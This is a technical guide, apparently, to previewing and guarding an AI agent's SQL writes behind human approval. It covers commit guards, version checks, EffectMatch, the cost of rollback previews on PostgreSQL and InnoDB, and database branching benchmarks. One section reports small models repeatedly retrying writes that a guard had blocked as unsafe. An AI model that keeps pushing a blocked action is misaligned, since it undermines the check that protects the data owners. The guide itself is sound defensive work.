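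Serializable isolation helps only if the wrapper repeats the check inside the real write's transaction. The wrapper can reread the 64 orders, compare them with the approved list, cancel them and commit. PostgreSQL then guarantees that the comparison still holds at the commit if the payment program and the other programs also use SERIALIZABLE. It doesn't check for this kind of conflict with transactions at lower isolation levels.

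### The ShiftGuard experiments

A guard can fail by letting through a write that has become unsafe or by blocking one that is still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a test system called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job, granting a role and deleting an unused file.

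The researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one operation, the agent's write would release a data snapshot that has passed validation and is at version 17. In the harmful case, another program marks the validation as failed, which raises the version to 18. In one harmless case, the program changes only an audit number, which also raises the version to 18. In another, it writes a note in a different table, and the version stays at 17.

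Each guard went through 3,520 trials with scripted proposals: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with none. The second program made its change at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write for any guard that did these in separate steps.

| Guard | Unsafe writes after 1,600 harmful changes | Needless blocks after 1,600 harmless changes | Median time |
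|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 0 | 0.22 ms |
| Read and check, then write | 1,600 | 0 | 0.30 ms |
| No change anywhere in the system | 0 | 1,600 | 0.13 ms |
| Same row version | 0 | 1,280 | 0.10 ms |
| Condition inside the write | 0 | 0 | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0 | 0 | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock, then check and write | 0 | 0 | 0.52 ms |
| Permission check elsewhere, then conditional write | 320 | 0 | 0.32 ms |

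Zheng and colleagues call the method in the second row a preflight check. It is an ordinary read followed by a write, not a rollback preview, but in both methods the data can change between the two steps. The researchers forced a harmful change into 1,600 of the 3,520 trials, and neither the preflight check nor the unguarded write stopped any of them. Each method was therefore unsafe in 45.5 percent of all trials, but this rate reflects the design of the experiment and does not estimate how often agents' writes go wrong.

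Each serializable transaction read the row, checked it and wrote to it, so none depended on an earlier transaction. They were slower because they had to restart in every trial where the row changed.

The row lock made the other program wait and never blocked the agent. The harmful change therefore arrived after the agent's write, and the researchers counted the write as safe. A shop might disagree, since the payment at 20:00 would be a harmful change that arrived after the write.

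### Races at realistic moments

In a second experiment, up to 16 programs changed rows at random moments, each about 20 times a second, while agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds before writing. Of the unguarded writes, 66 percent were unsafe with 16 programs, the longer pause and mostly harmful changes. With the preflight check, at most 0.2 percent of writes were unsafe in any set-up, a far better result than in the forced races. The check reads the row just before the write, so another program has less than a millisecond to change it in between.

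Human approval removes that advantage. If the wrapper relies on what it read during the preview, the gap is 16 hours rather than a fraction of a millisecond, and the unguarded write is the closer comparison. The agent's own WHERE clause offers some protection because the second run skips any orders that customers have paid for. An UPDATE that picks its rows only by number lacks this protection.

The timed races also show that a version guard can block many attempts needlessly on busy data. With 16 programs and the longer pause, it needlessly blocked 4.8 percent of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 percent when seven-tenths were. In that second case, the agents safely completed 77.8 percent of their attempts with conditions inside the write, but only 33.5 percent with the version guard.

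The conditions' perfect score in the forced races depends on choosing the right conditions. The researchers wrote them for these 16 operations and also built the checker that judged the results. When they removed the condition about current permissions, a fifth of the harmful changes led to unsafe writes. They also tested five dangers the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition guard missed all five in every trial. The version guard stopped three of them because it reacts to any change in the row, even one nobody anticipated.

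Version numbers are therefore the better choice for a few valuable rows that rarely change, since a needless block only requires another preview. Conditions are more practical for rows that change constantly, provided that someone who knows the data has written the conditions.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard needs the version number that was current when the agent read the row. The agent can pass this number along with its statement, but language models don't always copy it correctly. In 43.7 percent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave a different number from the one it had read.

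A wrong version number usually just causes a needless block. But suppose the row is at version 17 and the model outputs 18. If someone then makes a harmful change, the row moves to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the write. In the main test, with 3,456 proposals from three small models, this led to unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions overall and 14.7 percent of Phi-4-mini's. With the same proposals, there were no unsafe writes when the software used the version number it had recorded itself.

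Larger models may copy the number more reliably. The two larger models in the study, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, caused unsafe writes in 1.1 and 0.1 percent of decisions. But the wrapper already has the correct number from its preview, so no model needs to copy it.

### Conditions that involve another table

Suppose that the shop records payments in a separate table and updates the order's status only once an hour. A payment then changes neither the order's status nor its version number, and every guard on the orders table misses it. The obvious solution is to add a condition to the real statement:

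```sql
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p
                  WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id)
```

Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of condition with an operation that deletes a file if nothing refers to it. They ran 100 trials in which another program added a reference to the file before the deletion started, and 100 in which it added one during the deletion.

| Guard | Reference added before the deletion | Reference added during the deletion |
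|---|---|---|
| Condition on the file's row only | 100 unsafe deletions | 100 unsafe deletions |
| With NOT EXISTS | 0 | 100 unsafe deletions |
| With NOT EXISTS, after locking the file's row | 0 | 0 |

The NOT EXISTS check failed in the overlapping case because the deletion used a snapshot of the data that PostgreSQL took before the other program committed. That program had already locked the file's row and added its reference, but the snapshot didn't include the uncommitted reference. The deletion waited for the lock until the other program committed, then continued with the old snapshot and found no reference.

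The version that worked first locks the row in a separate statement and checks for references in the next one. Applied to an order, it looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL READ COMMITTED;
SELECT 1 FROM orders WHERE order_id = 57130 FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE orders AS o SET status = 'canceled'
WHERE o.order_id = 57130 AND o.status = 'unpaid'
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p
                  WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id);
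COMMIT;
```

If a payment is in progress, the SELECT waits for it to finish. The UPDATE then starts with a new view of the data, which includes the payment. This requires READ COMMITTED isolation, because REPEATABLE READ would keep the view from before the wait. In the study, the extra lock raised the median time of a deletion from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The method works only if the payment program locks the order too. With a foreign key from payments to orders, PostgreSQL locks the order automatically whenever a program adds a payment. Without the key, any program that skips the lock can still add a payment between the preview and the commit.

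### Comparing the second run with the approved result

All these guards check the data before the write. The wrapper can also run the approved statement, record its effects as it did in the preview, and compare the two records before it commits. For the unpaid orders, the comparison would show three missing orders and three unexpected ones, and the wrapper would roll back.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which works much like this on PostgreSQL. The application specifies in advance which changes it approves. EffectMatch locks the tables concerned, runs the agent's statement in a transaction, forces any deferred checks to run, and collects the changes, including those made by triggers. It commits that same transaction only if the changes exactly match the approved ones. It holds the locks while it runs the statement and compares the changes,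 not for the hours a person takes to decide.

One test of EffectMatch used three database tasks and added triggers that wrote an extra row, removed a row or altered a value. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs and committed all nine correct ones. Rules that examined only the SQL text accepted all 27 faulty runs, because the text was the same in each. The test was small, with each case run three times.

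A larger test, closer to a preview, used 206 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. For each task, the researchers saved the result of a correct run as the approved result. EffectMatch then committed all 618 correct runs and none of the runs where a missing or repeated step had led to a wrong result. The tasks ran in a simulator on private copies of the data, so the test doesn't show how often changes by other users would interrupt such a comparison on a busy database.

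A wrapper that compares the second run with the preview has to ignore differences that are bound to occur, such as different sequence numbers in new rows and a later time in a `canceled_at` column. The comparison also can't show whether the change is still wanted. If the manager has since given customers another week, the second run may still match the preview exactly, so the wrapper also has to check that the approval still stands.

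EffectMatch treats an approval as used from just before the statement runs, even if the software then crashes and nothing is committed. With the `approvals` table above, a rollback makes the approval valid again. That is convenient for ordinary row changes, but if a trigger sends a refund request before the crash, a retry could send a second one. For statements with external effects, the wrapper should therefore mark the approval as used in a separate transaction and commit it before running the statement.

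### Retries after a block

A guard that stops a write also has to tell the agent why, and the wording matters. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had made the agent's action unsafe and the agent should have abandoned it. They varied the guard's message and recorded how often four small models retried the same write.

| Message to the agent | Tried again |
|---|---|
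| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the row | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current row | 26.6% |
| A required condition no longer holds, with the current row | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

A version conflict message describes a technical problem, and retrying is a reasonable response to many such problems. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, retried in 86.7 percent of cases even when it was shown the current row. When it was told that a condition had failed, it retried in 13.3 percent. Naming the condition, the last step in the table, made a difference of less than five percentage points, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

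The guard would have blocked these repeated attempts too, so they did no damage. In a system with previews, however, an agent that keeps trying may generate repeated approval requests for a change nobody should make. The wrapper should return a message such as "order 57130 is now paid" and treat any new attempt as a new proposal. If the reviewer has already checked most of the rows, the next preview can start with the differences: three orders that customers have since paid for and three new ones that nobody has reviewed.

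## The load on a live database, and previews on a copy

Running a statement and rolling it back takes the database almost as much work as committing it. The server finds the rows, locks them, changes them and writes to its log while the shop's customers are using the same machine. This hardly matters for 212 customer rows, but previewing a change to two million rows, or a schema change on a busy table, can slow the shop down or briefly stop it.

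### Locks until the rollback

When a preview deletes the 212 customers, PostgreSQL locks each row until the rollback. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, other sessions can still read these rows but can't change or lock them. If one of the 37 real customers tries to change her address, the request waits. She can't place an order either, because the foreign key makes PostgreSQL take a light lock on her row when the shop adds an order, and the pending deletion blocks even that lock. An UPDATE normally takes a weaker lock than a DELETE and allows new orders, unless it changes a column with a unique index, such as an email address.

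Two sessions can also block each other. Suppose a preview has changed order 42 and is waiting to change order 57130, while the payment program has changed 57130 and is waiting to change 42. PostgreSQL detects this deadlock and aborts one of the two transactions, but according to its manual, users should not rely on which one it aborts. The preview usually times out first, because the wrapper limits lock waits to half a second and PostgreSQL by default checks for deadlocks only after a session has waited one second.

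DROP TABLE, TRUNCATE and many forms of ALTER TABLE take an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock on the whole table, the only lock that blocks even ordinary reads. Adding a column may take a few milliseconds, but no other session can read the table until the preview rolls back. The wrapper should therefore collect its results quickly and leave any slow comparison until after the rollback.

Waiting for such a lock can do more damage than holding it. Suppose the wrapper previews an ALTER TABLE on the orders table while a three-minute monthly report is reading it. The ALTER TABLE has to wait for the report. Bytebase's *Postgres Timeout Explained* points out that a transaction waiting for a lock also blocks later transactions that need a conflicting one, so every new query on orders queues behind the ALTER TABLE, even though it could have run alongside the report. Without a time limit on the wait, the shop's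 order pages could hang for up to three minutes because of a change nobody has approved.

### Two million dead rows

Suppose the shop keeps two million page views in a table, each taking up 200 bytes, and the agent proposes to put the country codes in capitals:

```sql
UPDATE page_views SET country = upper(country);
```

PostgreSQL doesn't overwrite a row when it updates it. It writes a complete new version and keeps the old one, because, as CYBERTEC's *VACUUM does not shrink my PostgreSQL table* notes, ROLLBACK would not work otherwise. The preview therefore writes this much to the table:

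```text
2,000,000 rows × 200 bytes = 400,000,000 bytes, or about 400 MB
```

After the rollback, no transaction will ever read the 400 MB of new versions, but these dead versions still occupy the table's pages, so the table has doubled in size. Its indexes may have grown too, since references to dead versions pile up in index pages, according to course material from Postgres Professional.

The log also grows, because PostgreSQL logs changes before the transaction commits or rolls back. The new versions add roughly another 400 MB to it. By default, PostgreSQL also logs a full copy of each page the first time it changes that page after a checkpoint (a regular point at which it brings the data files up to date), which could add about 400 MB more. Replicas that follow this log receive all of it and end up with the same dead rows.

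PostgreSQL's VACUUM command, which normally runs automatically in the background, later clears away the dead row versions. *Transactions and Vacuums or How PostgreSQL Roombas Your Data* (2025) describes the space as reclaimed for later use, meaning that the table can fill it with new rows but the file usually stays the same size. VACUUM can return space to the disk if the pages at the end of the file are empty. This is more likely after a rolled-back update than after a committed one, because a rollback leaves the newest row versions dead. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, VACUUM also causes a lot of disk traffic, which can slow other sessions. If the agent corrects its statement four times and the wrapper previews all five versions before VACUUM runs, the table contains 2 GB of dead rows.

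A previewed DELETE puts less load on the database because it writes no new row versions. PostgreSQL marks the rows as deleted and, after the rollback, ignores the marks. Until its transaction ends, though, any preview can delay cleanup in every table of that database, because VACUUM must keep all old row versions that the transaction might still read.

### Slow rollbacks in InnoDB

In PostgreSQL the rollback is almost instant, since the server only records that the transaction aborted. MySQL's InnoDB changes the row in place and saves the old values in an undo log, so a commit is quick but a rollback has to restore the old values row by row. According to MySQL's manual, undoing a very large transaction can take several times as long as making the changes. Killing the server process doesn't help, because InnoDB resumes the rollback after the restart.

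InnoDB holds the row locks until the rollback has finished. If the update takes one minute and the rollback three, the preview locks the page-view rows for four minutes.

Time limits offer less protection in MySQL than in PostgreSQL. The `max_execution_time` setting applies only to SELECT statements, so the wrapper needs its own timer and has to send KILL QUERY when the time is up. InnoDB then has to undo everything the statement has done. Stopping a large change halfway may therefore be slower than letting it finish, so the wrapper should estimate the size of a change before starting it.

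### What to conclude from a timeout

On PostgreSQL, the `lock_timeout` and `statement_timeout` settings from the basic procedure leave gaps. postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings, explains that the lock limit applies separately to each wait. An UPDATE that waits 0.4 seconds for each of ten rows spends four seconds waiting without ever reaching a limit of half a second. `statement_timeout` covers one statement at a time, so a preview with six statements could run for almost 30 seconds under a five-second limit. Two more settings close these gaps:

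```sql
SET LOCAL idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '2s';
SET LOCAL transaction_timeout = '15s';
```

If the wrapper crashes between two statements, PostgreSQL ends the idle session after two seconds, rolls back the transaction and releases its locks. Microsoft lists this idle timeout as off by default on its hosted PostgreSQL. `transaction_timeout`, added in PostgreSQL 17, limits how long the whole preview can run. The wrapper should set these limits only for its own transactions, because server-wide limits would also cut off backups and long reports.

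The best limits depend on the purpose. Bytebase suggests a separate account for schema changes with a ten-second lock limit. That may be reasonable for an approved change late at night, but a preview at noon with the same limit could needlessly make customers wait ten seconds.

The reviewer can't tell from a timeout whether the statement is right. If the lock limit stopped the preview, another session was using the rows or the table, and the wrapper can try again a little later. If the statement limit stopped it, the statement is probably large or slow, and automatic retries make things worse. An UPDATE that PostgreSQL cancels halfway through the page views has already written 200 MB of dead rows, so five attempts would leave a gigabyte.

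If the preview times out, the wrapper should report "no preview available" and withhold approval. Running the statement anyway without a time limit would be a mistake, because the real run takes the same locks for longer and nobody has seen the list of changes. Instead, the agent can split the job into batches of perhaps 10,000 rows, someone can schedule the preview for a quiet hour, or the wrapper can run the preview on a copy of the database.

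### How a database branch works

A rollback preview needs a writable copy. A read-only replica already has the data and would take load off the main server, but it rejects every UPDATE and DELETE. It is still useful for EXPLAIN estimates and SELECT counts. An administrator can turn a replica into an independent, writable server, but it then stops receiving changes from production.

Copying a large database in full can take hours. A database branch avoids most of that copying by using a technique called copy-on-write. The branch is a separately writable copy that starts with references to the storage blocks production already uses. When a statement on the branch changes a block, the storage system writes a new block for the branch and leaves production's block alone. The page-view update would add about 800 MB to the branch. About half would be new row versions, and the rest would be new copies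 of the old blocks, which change because PostgreSQL marks each old version as replaced. Deleting the branch removes all of this data, and production has no dead rows to clean up.

*BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which providers implement database branching. Xata and TigerData, two hosted PostgreSQL services, copy storage blocks underneath an ordinary PostgreSQL server. Neon, another hosted service, records the position in the transaction log where the branch separates from its parent and rebuilds pages from the log on demand. Dolt has its own storage engine, which, like the version-control program Git, identifies each piece of data by a hash of its contents and represents a branch as a pointer to a tree of these pieces.

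PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database by itself if the file system supports copy-on-write, as XFS and Btrfs do:

```sql
SET file_copy_method = 'clone';
CREATE DATABASE preview_318
TEMPLATE shop_copy STRATEGY = file_copy;
```

PostgreSQL can't clone a database while anyone is connected to it, and the shop can't disconnect its website for every preview. The shop can instead keep a standing copy, such as last night's backup, and clone that. A clone runs on the same server as its original, so the standing copy should be on a different machine from production.

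On a branch, the wrapper can commit. PostgreSQL then runs deferred checks and triggers automatically, as in production. Procedures that commit after every batch can run to the end, as can VACUUM and CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY. Operations that survive a rollback, such as `setval` or an ALTER TABLE on MySQL, change only the branch. The reviewer can also take all night to inspect the result in a test version of the shop's website without holding any locks in production.

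### What a branch leaves unsolved

A branch of the shop's database includes the trigger that refunds customers' cards, so if the agent cancels order 57130 on a branch with internet access, the payment provider receives a real request to refund €80. A commit on the branch also sends requests that a rollback would have discarded. Before the agent's statement runs, the wrapper has to block outgoing connections, replace any stored passwords and access keys, and stop scheduled jobs. It also has to prevent duplicate messages, because the outbox table may contain messages that production hasn't sent yet, and a worker program connected to the branch would send them too.

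With the network blocked, a preview can't show how the payment provider would respond. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Data Environments* that outside services would need their own versioned interfaces, or that the software would have to imitate those services, for instance by replaying recorded responses. Many payment providers offer a test mode, which is close enough for most previews.

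The copy also goes out of date. A branch from 17:00 doesn't contain the payments that arrive during the night, so the production run still needs a commit guard. According to Ang, Durand and colleagues' comparison, Neon has no merge function, so the wrapper has to run the approved statement again on the main database. That run still locks two million rows and writes 400 MB, but production does this only once because the preview ran on the branch.

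A branch also doesn't reliably show how long the real run will take. The statement can run faster there because no customers use the branch, so it never waits for a lock, but it can also run slower because Neon may first have to rebuild pages that production already has in memory. A branch of production contains real customers' names and addresses, so anyone who opens it needs the same permission as for the original.

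### BranchBench

Besides previewing writes, agents can use branches to try several solutions separately and keep the best one. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches and did 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. The paper gives no absolute numbers and doesn't explain whether the ratios are per user, per task or in total, so the figures show little more than the direction of the difference.

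Ang, Durand and colleagues built their benchmark for this kind of use. One step consists of creating a branch, changing it, running queries to judge the result and possibly deleting the branch. The researchers combined such steps into five workloads:

- software development, in which agents change tables and test the application
- failure reproduction, in which an agent replays old transactions to find the one that caused an error
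- data cleaning, in which agents compare different corrections
- Monte Carlo tree search, a method that extends the most promising of many partial plans
- simulation, with 1,000 random versions of the future

The tests covered Neon, Xata, TigerData, Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version, PostgreSQL's own clones, and ordinary PostgreSQL transactions with savepoints, which mark points inside a transaction that a program can roll back to. Each workload had a two-hour limit. The table gives the number of completed steps for three of the systems.

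| Workload | Steps | Neon | Dolt | Transactions with savepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All | Unable to run it |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | All | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All | Unable to run it |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 | Unable to run it |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown | All |

No system finished all five workloads. Neon's service allowed only 20 active branches at a time. TigerData finished failure reproduction, but slow branch creation and undocumented request limits caused problems in the other workloads. Xata has no results because the company switched off the researchers' access during the tests.

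Neon starts a separate server process with its own computing power for each branch, which keeps queries fast. But in tests by Ang and colleagues, it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Part of Neon's delay was network traffic, because the researchers used Neon's hosted service and ran Dolt on their own machine. In the software development test, Neon used 4 GB of extra storage after completing only a quarter of the steps, while Dolt used 93 MB. The researchers treat Neon's storage figures as rough because the service updates them only once an hour.

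These failures are weak evidence against using branches for previews. A preview needs one branch for a few minutes, so a limit of 20 would affect few organizations. The workload closest to a preview is failure reproduction, in which a single worker creates ten branches one after another. On each branch, it makes 5 schema changes and 45 row changes, runs a query and deletes the branch. Every system except Xata completed it. Dolt's slowdown is also less of a concern, because in a separate test with only one branch in use, the number of other branches did not affect its read speed.

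The benchmark also tests transactions with savepoints, which work much like a rollback preview. They completed both workloads that discard every branch immediately, and starting a transaction was faster than creating any kind of branch. But the tests had no other users, so the transactions' locks delayed no one. On a busy shop's database, transactions would look worse than they did in these tests, but branches would not.

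### Chronos and branches across several stores

A shop's data is rarely all in one database. Suppose each order also has an invoice in a folder and an entry in a search index. If an agent merges two customers' accounts, a branch of only the database shows the changed orders but not the renamed invoices or the outdated search results.

*CHRONOS* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that adds branches to several stores at once. It works with PostgreSQL, SQLite, the analytical database DuckDB, the vector database Qdrant and its own file system. Chronos gives each branch a range of whole numbers and a reading position within that range. It also labels every version of a row with a range, and a branch sees the version whose range contains its reading position.

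For example, production might own the numbers 0 to 99, and an unpaid order has the label 0 to 99. Chronos creates a preview branch by giving it the numbers 2 to 49 and moving production's reading position to 50. The branch reads at 2. Both positions fall within the order's label, so both see the same row and Chronos has copied nothing. If the agent now cancels the order on the branch, Chronos splits the label:

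| Version of the order | Label | Visible to |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 0 to 1 | Neither |
| Canceled | 2 to 49 | The preview branch |
| Unpaid | 50 to 99 | Production |

Each query needs only one extra condition, no matter how many branches exist. The same method works for files and search entries because most stores can filter records by a number.

To merge a branch, Chronos compares it and the target with their common starting point. If both have changed the same record in different ways, a person, an agent or a rule has to choose between the changes. Chronos then writes the changes to every store under a range that the target doesn't read yet. Once all the stores have saved them, a single transaction moves the target's reading position, which makes all the changes visible at once.

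In one test, agents investigated separate failures and each merged a report, a database record and a search entry into a shared branch. With 32 agents and no coordination between the stores, only 10 investigations finished without an incomplete merge being visible. Chronos had no incomplete merges with up to 128 agents. With 32 agents, it took 378 seconds, compared with 6,876 seconds when a lock let only one agent work at a time. That lock covered each agent's whole investigation, so a lock around only the merge would probably have come much closer to Chronos's time.

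Zhou and colleagues also reran BranchBench. Chronos completed all five workloads and finished the tree search 6 times as fast as Dolt. Some other results differed from the original study's. Neon's limit was 25 branches instead of 20, and PostgreSQL clones on Btrfs completed all five workloads instead of two. Such limits depend on the provider and the set-up, so a team should test its own.

Chronos can't yet enforce integrity constraints inside the databases, which is a serious weakness for previews. An ordinary foreign key with ON DELETE CASCADE relies on that enforcement, so a preview of the 212 deletions would probably miss the 1,460 orders. All access must also go through Chronos, and PostgreSQL handled 1.18 to 1.75 times as many transactions without Chronos as with it. A shop would have that overhead on every query in exchange for lightweight branches.

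Even Chronos doesn't branch the agent's own program. *Agentic Data Environments* describes an agent that inspects a table in Python, then tries new table designs. After the wrapper discards the database branch, Python may still hold the discarded design in memory, so the agent's next statement can refer to a column that doesn't exist. The researchers' prototype saves a program's memory and files together, which takes 1.46 seconds for 1 GB. For a simple preview, restarting the agent's program is easier.

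### Choosing where to run the preview

The live database is the better place to preview small row changes. Previewing a deletion of 212 customers holds locks for a fraction of a second, and the result includes an order placed a moment earlier. Setting up a branch, cutting off its network access and deleting it would take far longer than the preview.

A branch is better for the page-view update and for schema changes that lock or rewrite a busy table. It is also the only option of the two for statements that commit by themselves or cannot run in a transaction. A branch also suits a job with many steps, particularly if the reviewer wants to try the result in the application before deciding.

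If the statement may call an outside service, the wrapper should preview it on a branch without network access, whatever the size of the change. If a team can't cut off the branch's network access, moving the preview there doesn't help, and the team should first change the trigger to write to an outbox.

Large changes to valuable data may justify both a preview on a copy and a check on the live database. The reviewer first examines the full result on a branch. Shortly before the real run, the wrapper counts the matching rows in production with an ordinary SELECT and compares their identifiers with the approved list. This shows whether the copy is too old to rely on before the wrapper changes two million rows.
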